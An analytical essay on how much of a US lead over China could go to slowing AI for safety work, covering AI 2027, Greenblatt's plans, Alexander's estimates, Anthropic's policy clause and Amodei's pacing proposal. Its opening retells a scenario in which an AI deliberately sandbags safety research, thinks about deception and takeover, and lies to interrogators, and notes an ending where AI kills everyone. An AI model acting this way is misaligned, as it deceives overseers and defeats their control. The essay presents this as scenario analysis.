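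OpenBrain then finds signs that Agent-4 is working against it. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety research, as if Agent-4 had been deliberately doing that work badly. Tools that read its internal activity also show it processing ideas about deception and AI takeover when its tasks give it no reason to. Each sign has a possible innocent explanation. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and go back to an older model, but the company's leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is close behind.

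In October, someone leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. After a public outcry, the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. Researchers who want to stop tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks and that the whole project depends on a system that may be hostile. Their opponents say a slowdown would give up America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or quickly negotiated a treaty. The chief executive suggests more safety training and better monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

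In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. No existing rule requires it to act, and nobody has specified what evidence or how large a lead would justify a slowdown. Unlike Amodei's example, the scenario does specify who decides.

The strongest evidence that Agent-4 is dangerous emerges only after the vote. OpenBrain first cuts the channel that copies of Agent-4 use to share their thoughts. Outside experts then question isolated copies about their past research and catch them in contradictory lies. OpenBrain shuts the system down only after this. A rule requiring proof of danger before any slowdown would have failed here, because the proof emerged as a result of the slowdown. The same problem could arise outside the story if a company is moving too fast to investigate ambiguous warnings.

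In *AI 2027*, the slowdown uses up the whole lead. OpenBrain spends October training Safer-1, which is easier to monitor than Agent-4 but less capable, speeding up AI research 20-fold compared with Agent-4's 70-fold. By December, the American and Chinese systems are at about the same level. OpenBrain has an aligned successor, Safer-2, in January 2028. The safety work therefore takes about three months, about a month longer than the lead lasts.

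OpenBrain makes up the difference with extra compute. In November the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to shut down the AI projects of the five next-best American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. By February 2028, OpenBrain is slightly ahead again. Its systems speed up its research 200 times, compared with 150 times at DeepCent, and American cyberattacks are slowing Chinese progress by 40%.

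Amodei would build a lead before using some of it to slow down, whereas OpenBrain uses its lead first and then builds another with compute from its American rivals. The government can merge these companies only once, so this approach can't be repeated. It also depends on strong security, because another theft during the slowdown could have put China ahead.

OpenBrain does not slow down a second time, despite its new lead. In April 2028, it has a superintelligent system, Safer-4, and its human researchers can no longer follow the work. The test results look good, but AI systems wrote most of the tests. Some researchers beg for more time and do not get it because DeepCent is still close behind, and nobody in the story says how far behind it would have to be.

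The American recovery also makes China less careful. In December, China wants both countries to slow down, but they reach no agreement because neither trusts the other to comply. Chinese officials suspect that their own system is misaligned, but they can't slow down without falling further behind, so they choose a quick fix, which fails. Amodei's example does not account for this effect, in which the lead that gives one country time to be careful also gives the other a reason to take more risks.

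The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is still fairly hopeful. American and Chinese AI systems negotiate a treaty in July 2028, and people survive and grow rich, although a small committee controls the most powerful American AI. In the race ending, an AI system kills everyone with a bioweapon once it has enough robots to do without people.

The contrast is not evidence that two months would be enough. The writers set out to describe a path on which people stay in control, so they made the safety work succeed in time. They also had AI systems do most of that work, and say that it would have taken hundreds of top human researchers many years. If they are right, a month of delay achieves little while people have to do the safety research themselves, and far more once AI systems can do research that people can check.

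The scenario also gives OpenBrain an unusually comfortable lead over its American competitors, which are three to nine months behind in late 2025. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a variant in which two American rivals are only one month behind at the start of 2027. In that case, as in the 2013 model, the nearest rival would limit how careful the leader could be, however far behind China was.

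### Greenblatt's plans

How much time a leader has may depend mainly on who is willing to act. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sorted strategies by the political will each one needs. The plans below run from the most political will to the least, and a fifth, Plan E, assumes even less.

| Plan | Who provides the time | Time available | What happens in that time |
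|---|---|---|---|
| A | Countries, through strong international cooperation | 10 years | Large investment in safety and a slow, controlled advance in AI |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Focused safety work |
| C | The leading AI company, from its own lead | 2 to 9 months | Work on misalignment, then a quick and possibly rough handover to AI systems |
| D | Nobody; a small team works inside the company | No set period | Whatever the team can do with limited compute |

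Under Plan A, safety work and AI progress continue side by side for a decade, slowly enough for people to keep control. Under Plan C, the company has only a few months. It can't expect to finish everything itself in that time, so it works on getting AI systems into a state where it can hand over to them.

Only Plans B and C depend on a lead in Amodei's sense. No country could build a ten-year lead, so Plan A needs other countries to slow down as well. Under Plan D the company may have a lead, but its managers won't give up much of it.

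Amodei's example falls between two of the plans. His two-year lead needs government action on the scale of Plan B, including tight export controls and protection from foreign spies. But the six months he would spend on safety is no more than one company might spend under Plan C. The government would do most of what Plan B requires and get half of Plan B's minimum time for safety, because Amodei wants to keep the other 18 months of the lead.

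AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* uses the same letters and calls Plan C "slowdown" and Plan D "race". In its version of Plan C, one or more fairly careful companies gather as much compute and power as they can and speed up, "in order to buy time to burn on alignment later". Speeding up leaves less time to be careful, as Amodei said of acceleration in general. It also gives rivals a reason to speed up, and if they do, the careful companies could reach the critical point with no more of a lead than before.

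Greenblatt tentatively put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A. In 2026 he wrote that he expected a significantly smaller reduction, and much would depend on how well people carried out the plan. Neither estimate shows how much an extra month of lead would reduce the risk, because Plan A also has more money, more cooperation and more determined governments.

The classification covers how much time a leader might have, but not when it should start using that time. A company with a nine-month lead could say it was following Plan C and still put off the safety work indefinitely. To turn Plan C into a slow-down condition, the company would have to name a capability or test result that would start the nine months.

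### Alexander's 2 percent

Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, replied in November 2025 to opponents of AI regulation, who often argue that even modest rules could make America lose its lead. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he estimated that America had ten times as much compute as China, and that this gave it a lead of one to two years.

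He then estimated the cost of the rules under discussion. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law would mainly require the largest companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report the results. Two non-profits, METR and Apollo Research, already did similar tests, on annual budgets that Alexander put at $5 million and $15 million. He assumed that a company would pay $25 million for the same work. Training GPT-6 might cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add at most about a thousandth to that cost.

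People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested that together these would add about 1% to the cost of training. He allowed another 1% for the rules that safety advocates might ask for next, such as outside audits and a way to verify where chips are. If training were 2% more expensive, a company that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could train one about 9.8 times as large.

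Alexander did not convert the 2% into time, but his figures can be used to do so. If a tenfold compute advantage equals a lead of 12 to 24 months, and every tenfold increase takes the same amount of time, then a cost increase by a factor of k shortens the lead by log₁₀(k) × 12 to 24 months. For k = 1.02, that is three to six days.

| Change | Compute advantage left | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| Training costs rise by 2% | 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days |
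| Training costs rise by 10% | 9.1 times | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Training costs double | 5 times | 4 to 7 months |
| America sells advanced chips to China | About 2 times | 8 to 17 months |

Alexander allowed that his estimate might be off by a factor of ten and that there might be ten such burdens. Together they would roughly double the cost of training, as in the third row, and he agreed that costs on that scale might decide a close race. The last row uses an IFP projection, which he cites, of how large chip sales to China would affect America's advantage. This comparison is rougher because IFP counted the compute each country would add in 2026, not its total. But it supports his main complaint, that some of the people who warn that safety rules will lose the race also want to sell China the chips.

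The calculation covers rules that make training slightly more expensive, but not slowdowns in which a company stops training, limits its research compute or waits for a safety result before continuing. Alexander discusses pauses separately and points out that most people who propose one want China to pause too. At his exchange rate, a six-month delay like Amodei's would equal giving up between 44% and 68% of America's training compute. Even a rule that made companies wait 30 days before starting to train their next model would shorten the lead by at least five times as much as his 2%.

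He adds in a footnote that even an agreed pause might favour China. America is mostly working on AI models, while China is still learning to make advanced chips. If a treaty stopped work on AI alone, China could keep improving its chips and end the pause in a stronger position. He thinks a fair treaty would have to limit Chinese chip development, compensate America in some other way, or be delayed five to ten years until China had caught up in chips.

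The weakest part of the calculation is probably the conversion of compute into time. Alexander estimates that a tenfold compute advantage should give a lead of at least 12 months, but Epoch AI found an average gap of seven months between American and Chinese models. The likely reason, which Alexander gives himself, is that new methods spread quickly between the two countries or that China steals them. He doubts that Chinese companies use compute more efficiently, and says most claims that they do, including early ones about DeepSeek, came from miscounting chips. If a tenfold advantage gave a lead of only seven months, the 2% would set America back about two days, so his conclusion about these particular rules would still hold.

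Alexander also thinks safety rules could lengthen the lead. SB 53 makes companies report how they protect unreleased model weights, which could help keep Chinese spies out, and chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. He accepts that the risk of losing to China might later become a good argument against safety rules, if much stricter ones arrived just as China solved its chip shortage. He expects China to become a serious competitor in compute by about 2035.

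### The share of the lead that each would spend

The proposals differ less in the number of months they would spend than in the share of the lead.

| Proposal | Lead | Time spent on safety | Share of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's example | 24 months | 6 months | 25% |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | 2 months | About 2 months | All of it |
| Greenblatt, Plan B | 1 to 3 years | Up to 1 to 3 years | Up to all of it |
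| Greenblatt, Plan C | 2 to 9 months | Up to 2 to 9 months | Up to all of it |
| Alexander's estimate for safety rules | 12 to 24 months | 3 to 6 days | Just under 1% |

Only Amodei's quarter, which is also the share in Aschenbrenner's 2024 example, was proposed as a sensible way to divide a lead. Alexander's 1% is the share of America's lead that a particular set of rules would use up, and he doesn't propose it as a limit. Greenblatt's figures show how much time each level of political will could provide. The committee in *AI 2027* votes to slow down because it fears its own AI system, without deciding what share of the lead to use, and the lead runs out before the work is finished.

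Much of the disagreement is about what a leader should keep after slowing down. Amodei would keep 18 months of lead so that America could stay ahead and negotiate from strength. OpenBrain keeps no lead in time, but its fivefold advantage in compute lets it pull ahead again within about two months. If compute can restore a lead that quickly, a country with a large advantage in chips could safely give up more than a quarter of its lead. That would not hold if China could steal or copy the results, because China could then keep erasing the lead each time America rebuilt it.

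## A 12-to-24-month target and an undefined "significant lead", January to August 2026

The 2025 figures came from an interview, a scenario and some blog posts. In 2026, Anthropic promised in its own rules to delay its work in some circumstances for as long as it had a "significant" lead. It also named a target of 12 to 24 months for the American lead over China. Two other groups treated slowing down as an option to prepare, and one of them proposed a slowdown that doesn't require a lead.

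### A buffer of no stated size

Amodei returned to the subject in January with the essay "The Adolescence of Technology". He thought that stopping AI or slowing it substantially was unrealistic, but that a slight slowdown was possible. He argued that denying autocracies chips and chipmaking equipment for a few years would give democracies a buffer, which they could use to build powerful AI more carefully while still finishing comfortably ahead. The argument had the same structure as his 2025 example but left out its figures of two years and six months.

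Amodei said that justifying much stronger government action would take "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today", and enough detail about the danger to write rules that might work. Until then he wanted limited rules. He didn't say what evidence would be strong enough. He also thought powerful AI might be only one or two years away. On that timetable, if convincing evidence took a year to appear, lawmakers would have at most a year to act on it.

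Quartz described his proposals as a way to buy time without freezing progress. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agreed with him about export controls but objected to the aggressively adversarial framing. The 2013 model partly supports that objection. In the model, the lead a careful developer needs grows with enmity, so treating China as an enemy to win a longer lead could also increase the lead required.

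### The "significant lead" clause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. From September 2023, the policy set capability thresholds and matched each with safeguards. Anthropic pledged to pause if a model was about to cross a threshold and the safeguards weren't ready. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for GovAI, that Anthropic dropped this pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

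In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the replacement. It applies if the company has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". The company must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, and it will delay development and deployment as needed to get one, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

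Anthropic doesn't define "significant" or "soon". For now, it defines "highly capable" as able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that this means doubling the overall speed of progress in AI capabilities, a higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity.

The lead in this clause is over other AI developers in any country. Anthropic could be a year ahead of every Chinese company and still have no duty to delay if another American company were only a month behind. Its duties depend on its rivals as follows.

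| Situation when Anthropic has or nears a highly capable model | Duty to delay |
|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have one | Yes, until it can show that the risk is under control or no longer believes its lead is significant |
| Every competitor at that level has strong safety measures | Yes, until its own measures are at least as good |
| A careless competitor is close behind or ahead | None |

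The last row is the case in which Amodei's argument holds that a developer can't afford to slow down.

The clause is more complete as a testable condition than most of the earlier proposals. It specifies an action, delay, and two events that would end it. It also binds a company that is ahead, whereas OpenAI's 2018 Charter clause applied only to a company that was behind. But the measure is a forecast of what competitors will soon build, the threshold has no number, and Anthropic itself judges whether it has reached the threshold. An Anthropic employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes the judgement calls on interpretation.

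The clause also requires stronger evidence to start a delay than to end one. Anthropic must delay only if it has "clear evidence" that nobody is close, but it can resume as soon as it stops believing that its lead is significant. Companies often keep their best models in-house for months, so clear evidence about competitors will be hard to get, and Anthropic could easily come to doubt its lead. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement.

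How long Anthropic could delay depends on the minimum for a "significant lead", which is undefined. Suppose Anthropic is four months ahead of its nearest competitor and stops completely while the competitor continues at full speed. If a significant lead means at least three months, Anthropic can delay for one month. If it means at least one month, the delay can last three, and if it means at least six, Anthropic has no duty to delay. Amodei's 2025 example can be read as the same kind of rule, in which only the part of a lead beyond 18 months may be used, but nobody knows the minimum for Anthropic's rule.

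### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic's main reason was that one company can't control the total risk. If a company paused while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. The thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not establish that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it had supported also produced ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. Governments had moved slowly, in a political climate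 hostile to regulation. One company might also be unable to provide some of the safeguards for more advanced models. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND judged its own highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible".

The tests' ambiguity is also a problem for the new clause. If Anthropic can't tell whether its own model has crossed a threshold, it will find it even harder to tell whether a competitor's unreleased model is about to cross one.

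Another reason for the change, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. The "significant lead" clause has a similar flaw, because Anthropic would trigger a delay by concluding that it was well ahead.

People disagree about how firm the old pledge was. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor on course to cause a global catastrophe. The second version was broader, saying that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always kept the ability to revise its commitments,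 but he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause alone. In the discussion of his piece on the forum LessWrong, one participant quoted an earlier promise to delay "if needed" and thought it would be odd to read that promise as lapsing whenever other developers failed to delay.

If the old escape clause was as broad as its second version suggests, the main change is in the default. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could relax them if competitors were careless. It now starts from weaker safeguards and must strengthen them only if competitors strengthen theirs or if it is clearly ahead. The new rule therefore favours carrying on when nobody can establish what competitors are doing, whereas the old one favoured caution.

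Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the update and later warmed to it. They think dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A real pause would also have been a credible warning to governments, while a published report in which Anthropic called the risk too high and then justified deployment would get less attention. But they had doubted Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also value the new Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months, although the company still largely evaluates its own work.

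Those reports could make the clause somewhat easier to check. If Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own impose a high risk across the industry, and goes ahead partly because competitors would impose that risk anyway, the report must compare Anthropic's capabilities and safeguards with theirs. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, must both approve the report. Anthropic may redact the public version, but outsiders could still learn how close it thought its competitors were when it decided against a delay.

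Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated 8 July, has the same clause. Anthropic now also states in the policy that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover. This makes a voluntary pause easier to imagine, but commits Anthropic only to considering one.

### Twelve to 24 months by 2028

On 14 May, Anthropic published *2028* (2026), a paper with two scenarios for the contest between America and China. Anthropic hoped democracies would have a "commanding lead" by 2028, and believed the United States and its allies could "lock in" one of 12 to 24 months if they acted soon. It estimated the existing lead at several months or more.

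The main measures would reduce China's access to American chips and models. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, more money to stop smugglers, and an end to Chinese companies' use of export-controlled chips in foreign data centres. It also wants a law making clear that hostile distillation is illegal, and help for American companies to detect it. Promoting American AI abroad, which is another of its aims, would do more for market share than for the lead in capability.

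Figures from IFP help explain the emphasis on loopholes. America and its allies have 50 to 100 times China's capacity to produce AI computing power, but American companies have only about ten times as much compute to use as Chinese companies. The advantage shrinks because Chinese companies also get compute through licensed chip sales, smuggling, foundries that make chips for Chinese front companies, and cloud services abroad. According to the White House, the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand.

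Anthropic does not show how it arrived at 12 to 24 months, but a rough calculation gives the same range. IFP cites an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability may fall at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would need up to a year to match the leader's present model, and a follower with a hundredth would need up to two. IFP thinks that tighter chip controls could push the compute advantage well past a hundredfold. But, as with Alexander's estimate, the present tenfold advantage has produced a shorter lead, of about eight months. The lead would therefore have to grow by four to 16 months to meet the target, and tighter chip controls alone might not be enough to reach 24 months.

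Anthropic argues in the paper that the lead would give democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules and norms. If American companies released much better models in 2028, China would not have similar ones until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic says the lead would also deter aggression, let defenders repair their computer systems first, and give Washington leverage with Beijing, including in talks on AI safety. It warns that a neck-and-neck race would tempt companies to release models without enough testing and make governments reluctant to regulate.

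It supports the last point with evidence about Chinese developers. Only three of the 13 leading Chinese companies had published any safety test results as of 2025. When tested with a common technique for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a good reason to worry about a Chinese lead, but they don't show that American companies become more careful as their own lead grows, which the argument for using a lead to slow down depends on.

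The paper does not specify when any of the 12 to 24 months would be used for safety work. In its favourable scenario, the lead is still growing in 2028 as allies, talent and customers gather around the leader, whereas using the lead for safety work would shrink it. Anthropic also rejects the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and expects the contest to continue indefinitely. If it does, the leader will never reach a point where it no longer needs its lead and can safely use it up.

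The readings of Amodei's 2025 example give some idea of how long a slowdown the target would allow. If America could use a quarter of its lead, it could slow down for three to six months. If it had to keep 18 months in hand, a 12-month lead would allow no slowdown and a 24-month lead would allow six months. Both leads count as success in the paper.

Reaching the national target would also not trigger the company's own clause, because that clause counts American rivals too. A law that slowed all American companies together would solve this. The paper suggests that governments would be more willing to regulate from a strong position, but Anthropic does not propose such a law in it.

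### Ding's objections

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied about two weeks later in his newsletter, ChinAI. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* challenges seven assumptions, two of which directly concern the size and timing of a lead.

The first is that everything important will happen within two years. In January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027. By May 2026 Anthropic's date was 2028. Ding complained in 2025 that this technology always seems to be two years away, and he expects next year's paper to warn of a limited window before 2030.

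The forecast slipped by one to two years in 16 months, about as much time as had passed. If that continued, a country that followed the paper would always be in the decisive last two years, so it would keep trying to widen its lead and never reach a calm period when it could use that lead to slow down. One delay doesn't establish a pattern, though. Amodei's January essay was also more cautious than the target date suggests. He saw a decent chance of powerful AI within one or two years, and a very strong chance within the next few.

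The second is that new capabilities will spread almost at once. Anthropic claims that a government controlling a new military capability could deploy it "in weeks, not years". Ding found that the more than ten general-purpose technologies he studied took far longer to change economies and armed forces. Electricity transformed militaries over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He also cites a recent OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up bad AI output, and they had to reorganise their work around supervising AI agents. A whole army or economy would need much longer to adjust.

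Ding uses slow diffusion to argue against hurried export controls. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, controls have more time to backfire by pushing China to build its own advanced chips. By the same reasoning, if a new model takes years to change the balance of power, a country loses little by being six months late with it, and a leader could give up more of its lead than Anthropic's account suggests. Ding also doubts that China would win by adopting AI faster, as it does in Anthropic's unfavourable scenario. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. If America is better at putting AI to use, it needs a smaller lead in models to stay ahead overall.

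Slow diffusion is less reassuring about loss of control, because a dangerous AI system inside a laboratory could do harm before any army or factory adopted it. One reader also complained that Ding did not take the possibility of very fast progress seriously. Ding acknowledges that recursive self-improvement might make AI different from earlier technologies, but most of his evidence comes from technologies that could not help build their successors.

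In a ChinAI footnote, Ding questions whether a large American lead would make AI safer. He cites the 2013 paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, but the passage he quotes is about how the number of teams affects the risk when each team knows only its own capability, not about the size of a lead. In the version of the model where everyone's capability is public, a larger lead lets the leader be more careful. But the model doesn't show that a real leader would be, so his doubt is still reasonable.

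### Preparing to slow down

Amodei has said that export controls, transparency laws and data on AI's effects on jobs are among the measures that "preserve optionality", but that they are not enough. IFP's report on automated AI research develops the idea of preserving optionality much further. It responds to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

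IFP considers the letter's warnings plausible but uncertain. It cites a simple METR forecast in which AI systems do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, but also notes that Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration in capabilities as of August 2026. It therefore does not call for a slowdown now. Its 23 recommendations are mostly steps that would be useful even if the danger proved small, such as better cyber defences, a larger budget for government AI testers, and earlier detection of new diseases.

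IFP's version of pacing is also narrow. Starting at a risk threshold, it would shift some people and compute away from automated research, and progress might still be much faster than today. IFP wants to prevent leaps like the one Claude Mythos made in hacking ability from happening every day.

A longer lead supports this plan by giving defenders more time before Chinese developers have the same capabilities, and by making it easier for American companies and officials to justify using compute for safety. But the trigger is the level of risk. If automated research crossed the threshold when America was only three months ahead, IFP's rule would still call for considering a shift of resources, whereas an advocate who required a two-year lead first would have to wait.

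IFP also expects better defences to raise the risk threshold, the level of capability at which pacing becomes necessary. That is sensible, since a hospital network with secure software can withstand a stronger hacking model. But it also gives opponents of a slowdown a reason to propose more defences instead, so it is important to agree on the thresholds before AI systems are close to them.

IFP puts much of its effort into verification, or ways for each side to check that the other is keeping an agreement. Devices in a data centre could record its power use and other signals to show what kind of work the chips are doing. Inspectors could rerun a small sample of computations to check them against what the owner declared. A trusted AI system could examine secret files, report only whether the agreement has been broken, and then have its memory wiped. None of these methods is mature, and by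 one optimistic count barely 50 people in the world work on them. IFP proposes a competition in which teams run small computing clusters under mock agreements and win prizes for cheating without being caught, or for catching others.

### A slowdown that both sides join

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, proposed a verified international slowdown lasting many years. This is closest in scale to Greenblatt's ten-year Plan A and far longer than a lead could allow. Even a 24-month lead, the top of Anthropic's target range, would allow at most 24 months of delay if the follower kept going at full speed and gained nothing from the leader's progress.

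A joint slowdown avoids this limit, because a follower that slows as much as the leader never catches up. For example, if both ran at a quarter of full speed for eight years, they would gain six years of delay, and America's lead would be the same at the end as at the start, whether it was two months, eight months or two years. America would therefore not need a lead of any particular size before starting a joint slowdown.

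The lead would still matter if either side cheated. Suppose America is eight months ahead, both sides are at quarter speed, and China secretly returns to full speed. China gains three quarters of a month every month and draws level in just under 11 months. If inspectors discover the breach after four months, America is still five months ahead. If the two sides had started level, China would be three months ahead by then. Better inspection can therefore make up for a shorter lead by detecting cheating sooner. China would also be at risk, since four months of American cheating would increase its eight-month deficit to 11 months.

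Such an agreement would be hard to reach. IFP thinks a reliable one today would probably require intrusive measures such as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. Building a longer American lead in the meantime could make agreement harder still. Ding argues that tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation with China, especially if verification comes to depend on mechanisms inside the chips. Fewer Chinese data centres would contain American chips designed to be checked as America got better at keeping its chips out of China. IFP nevertheless recommends both tighter controls and work on verification, and hopes the lead will give Washington more leverage in the negotiations.

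## Pacing limited by the size of the lead, September to November 2026

In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, Amodei asks AI companies to improve their models more slowly, though in January he had thought a substantial slowdown unrealistic. He treats the American lead as the limit on how much they can slow down. In a second part, published on 30 November, he proposes legislation and gives some of the waiting periods in days.

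### What persuaded him

In January, Amodei wanted stronger evidence of danger before he would support much stronger government action. By September, he was concerned that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face, which he refused to treat as one company's mistake because milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He called the growth a "warning sign that we need to slow down", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*.

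The evidence of acceleration grew over the autumn, but people still dispute it. In November, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports METR's estimate that perhaps 80% of the speed-up came from AI doing AI research. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee, relays two reasons for doubt: Anthropic had removed a lot of the data from the public version, and its even faster growth in spending on compute might explain much of the progress.

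Neither of Amodei's reasons concerns the size of the lead. In his 2025 example, America slowed down when it was two years ahead. In the November essay, as Freedom Bunker reports, he wrote that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. By then he had spent 11 weeks asking the American companies to slow down, so the two years in his example was not a threshold. He now uses the danger to decide when to slow down and the lead to decide by how much.

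He hopes to gain an "extra year or two", which the Indian Express reports he would use to run AI development more carefully, align models with human values, work out what happens inside them, and test them for longer. That figure is not a minimum, or a lead that America must have before it starts.

### A ceiling that permits doing nothing

Amodei's claim about the lead, as Bauschard reports it, is that democracies can slow AI development only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, those projects could pull ahead. Let L be the lead and D the total delay that democracies accept, both in months. The claim is then

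D ≤ L.

Amodei's claim sets a maximum delay, equal to the size of the lead, but no minimum. If America is nine months ahead, it can delay by up to nine months, and if it is 24 months ahead, by up to 24 months, but in neither case does it have to delay at all. A slow-down condition would need a different form, such as a minimum delay that applies once the lead reaches a certain size. Amodei's claim specifies neither that minimum delay nor the lead that would trigger it.

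The ceiling also doesn't fit easily with Amodei's wish to keep the lead "as large as possible". If chips, security and everything else stay the same, America would keep the largest lead by not slowing down at all. If D can rise all the way to L, America could end up level with China. Amodei presumably wants something in between, but he would have to say how many months of lead America should have left at the end. His 2025 example left 18 months. The present lead is smaller than that, so keeping 18 months in reserve would rule out the slowdown he now wants.

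Even by his own estimate of a six-to-12-month lead, this limit allows one extra year only if the lead is the full 12 months and America uses all of it.

### How the three steps affect the lead

Amodei's plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order. They make very different demands on the lead.

Embedding outside experts in each company as evaluators would use up almost none of the lead, because it doesn't slow anything down. The experts would have access similar to an employee's, including desks, badges and company laptops, according to The Indian Express. They would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices. Others can trust a slowdown only with this step in place, because they can't otherwise tell whether a company has really cut back its research. Anthropic committed to this step alone and has since begun working with such evaluators.

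Coordination among democracies is the step that would reduce their lead, because Chinese companies would carry on while companies in democracies agreed on common safety standards and on limits to what Amodei calls "unchecked AI progress". The size of the lead therefore limits how much they could slow down. Coordination would also address the problem of domestic rivals, which are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei warns that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

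Global coordination need not use up any lead, because China would slow down too. But according to Kumari, Amodei would accept an agreement only if it could be verified, or if it were limited enough that breaking it would not bring an existential military advantage. The narrowest agreements would ban certain dangerous uses of AI. More ambitious ones would require tests for acute risks, create a global standards body or limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. He thinks a broad limit on the overall pace of AI would be much harder, because the temptation to cheat could be enormous.

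A longer lead makes cheating less dangerous for America, so more agreements would pass his test. That is one reason he wants a large lead even while slowing down. He also wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give companies time without sacrificing America's lead. This could be true of an agreement with China, but it's harder to see how it could be true of a slowdown among democracies alone, unless they also held China back.

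### Slowing down and widening the lead at once

Amodei's plan includes holding China back. In his September essay, he asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also wanted action against chip smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres. The Indian Express reports that he thought a wider lead over the next three to five years could give both sides more room to negotiate limits later.

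A rough calculation shows how much of a slowdown these measures could allow. IFP estimated a lead of about eight months in 2026 and a best case of over two years. If better controls brought the lead to 24 months after four years with American companies going at full speed, the lead would grow by 16 months in 48, or a third of a month every month. American companies could then run at two thirds of full speed for the whole four years and still be eight months ahead at the end. This would delay their progress by 16 months, which is within Amodei's "year or two".

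The weakness is timing, because at that rate the first year brings only four months of delay, and export controls probably take effect more slowly at the start than a constant rate implies. Amodei was worried about the next six to 12 months, when he feared a swarm could take over the internet. To get much more time that early, America would have to draw on the eight-month lead it already has. The calculation also uses IFP's best case, so a less successful policy would allow a shorter delay.

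Amodei wants to guard the lead closely because he sees two dangers in China leading. In the passage Bauschard quotes, he says Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. Even if they avoided those risks, he thinks China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

Bauschard accepts that America can't stop while China continues, but he doubts that a lead in models would translate directly into military power, since drones also need minerals, factories, energy and trained engineers. He would judge a lead by whether it lets one side do something the other can't counter. An AI system that could attack American weapons undetected would matter far more than one place on a general leaderboard. On this view, L in the ceiling should measure particular military capabilities, and the number of months could differ for each.

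He also cites FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned in March 2025 that if China's leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. A very large lead could therefore be dangerous in itself, which is a reason to doubt that the lead should be "as large as possible".

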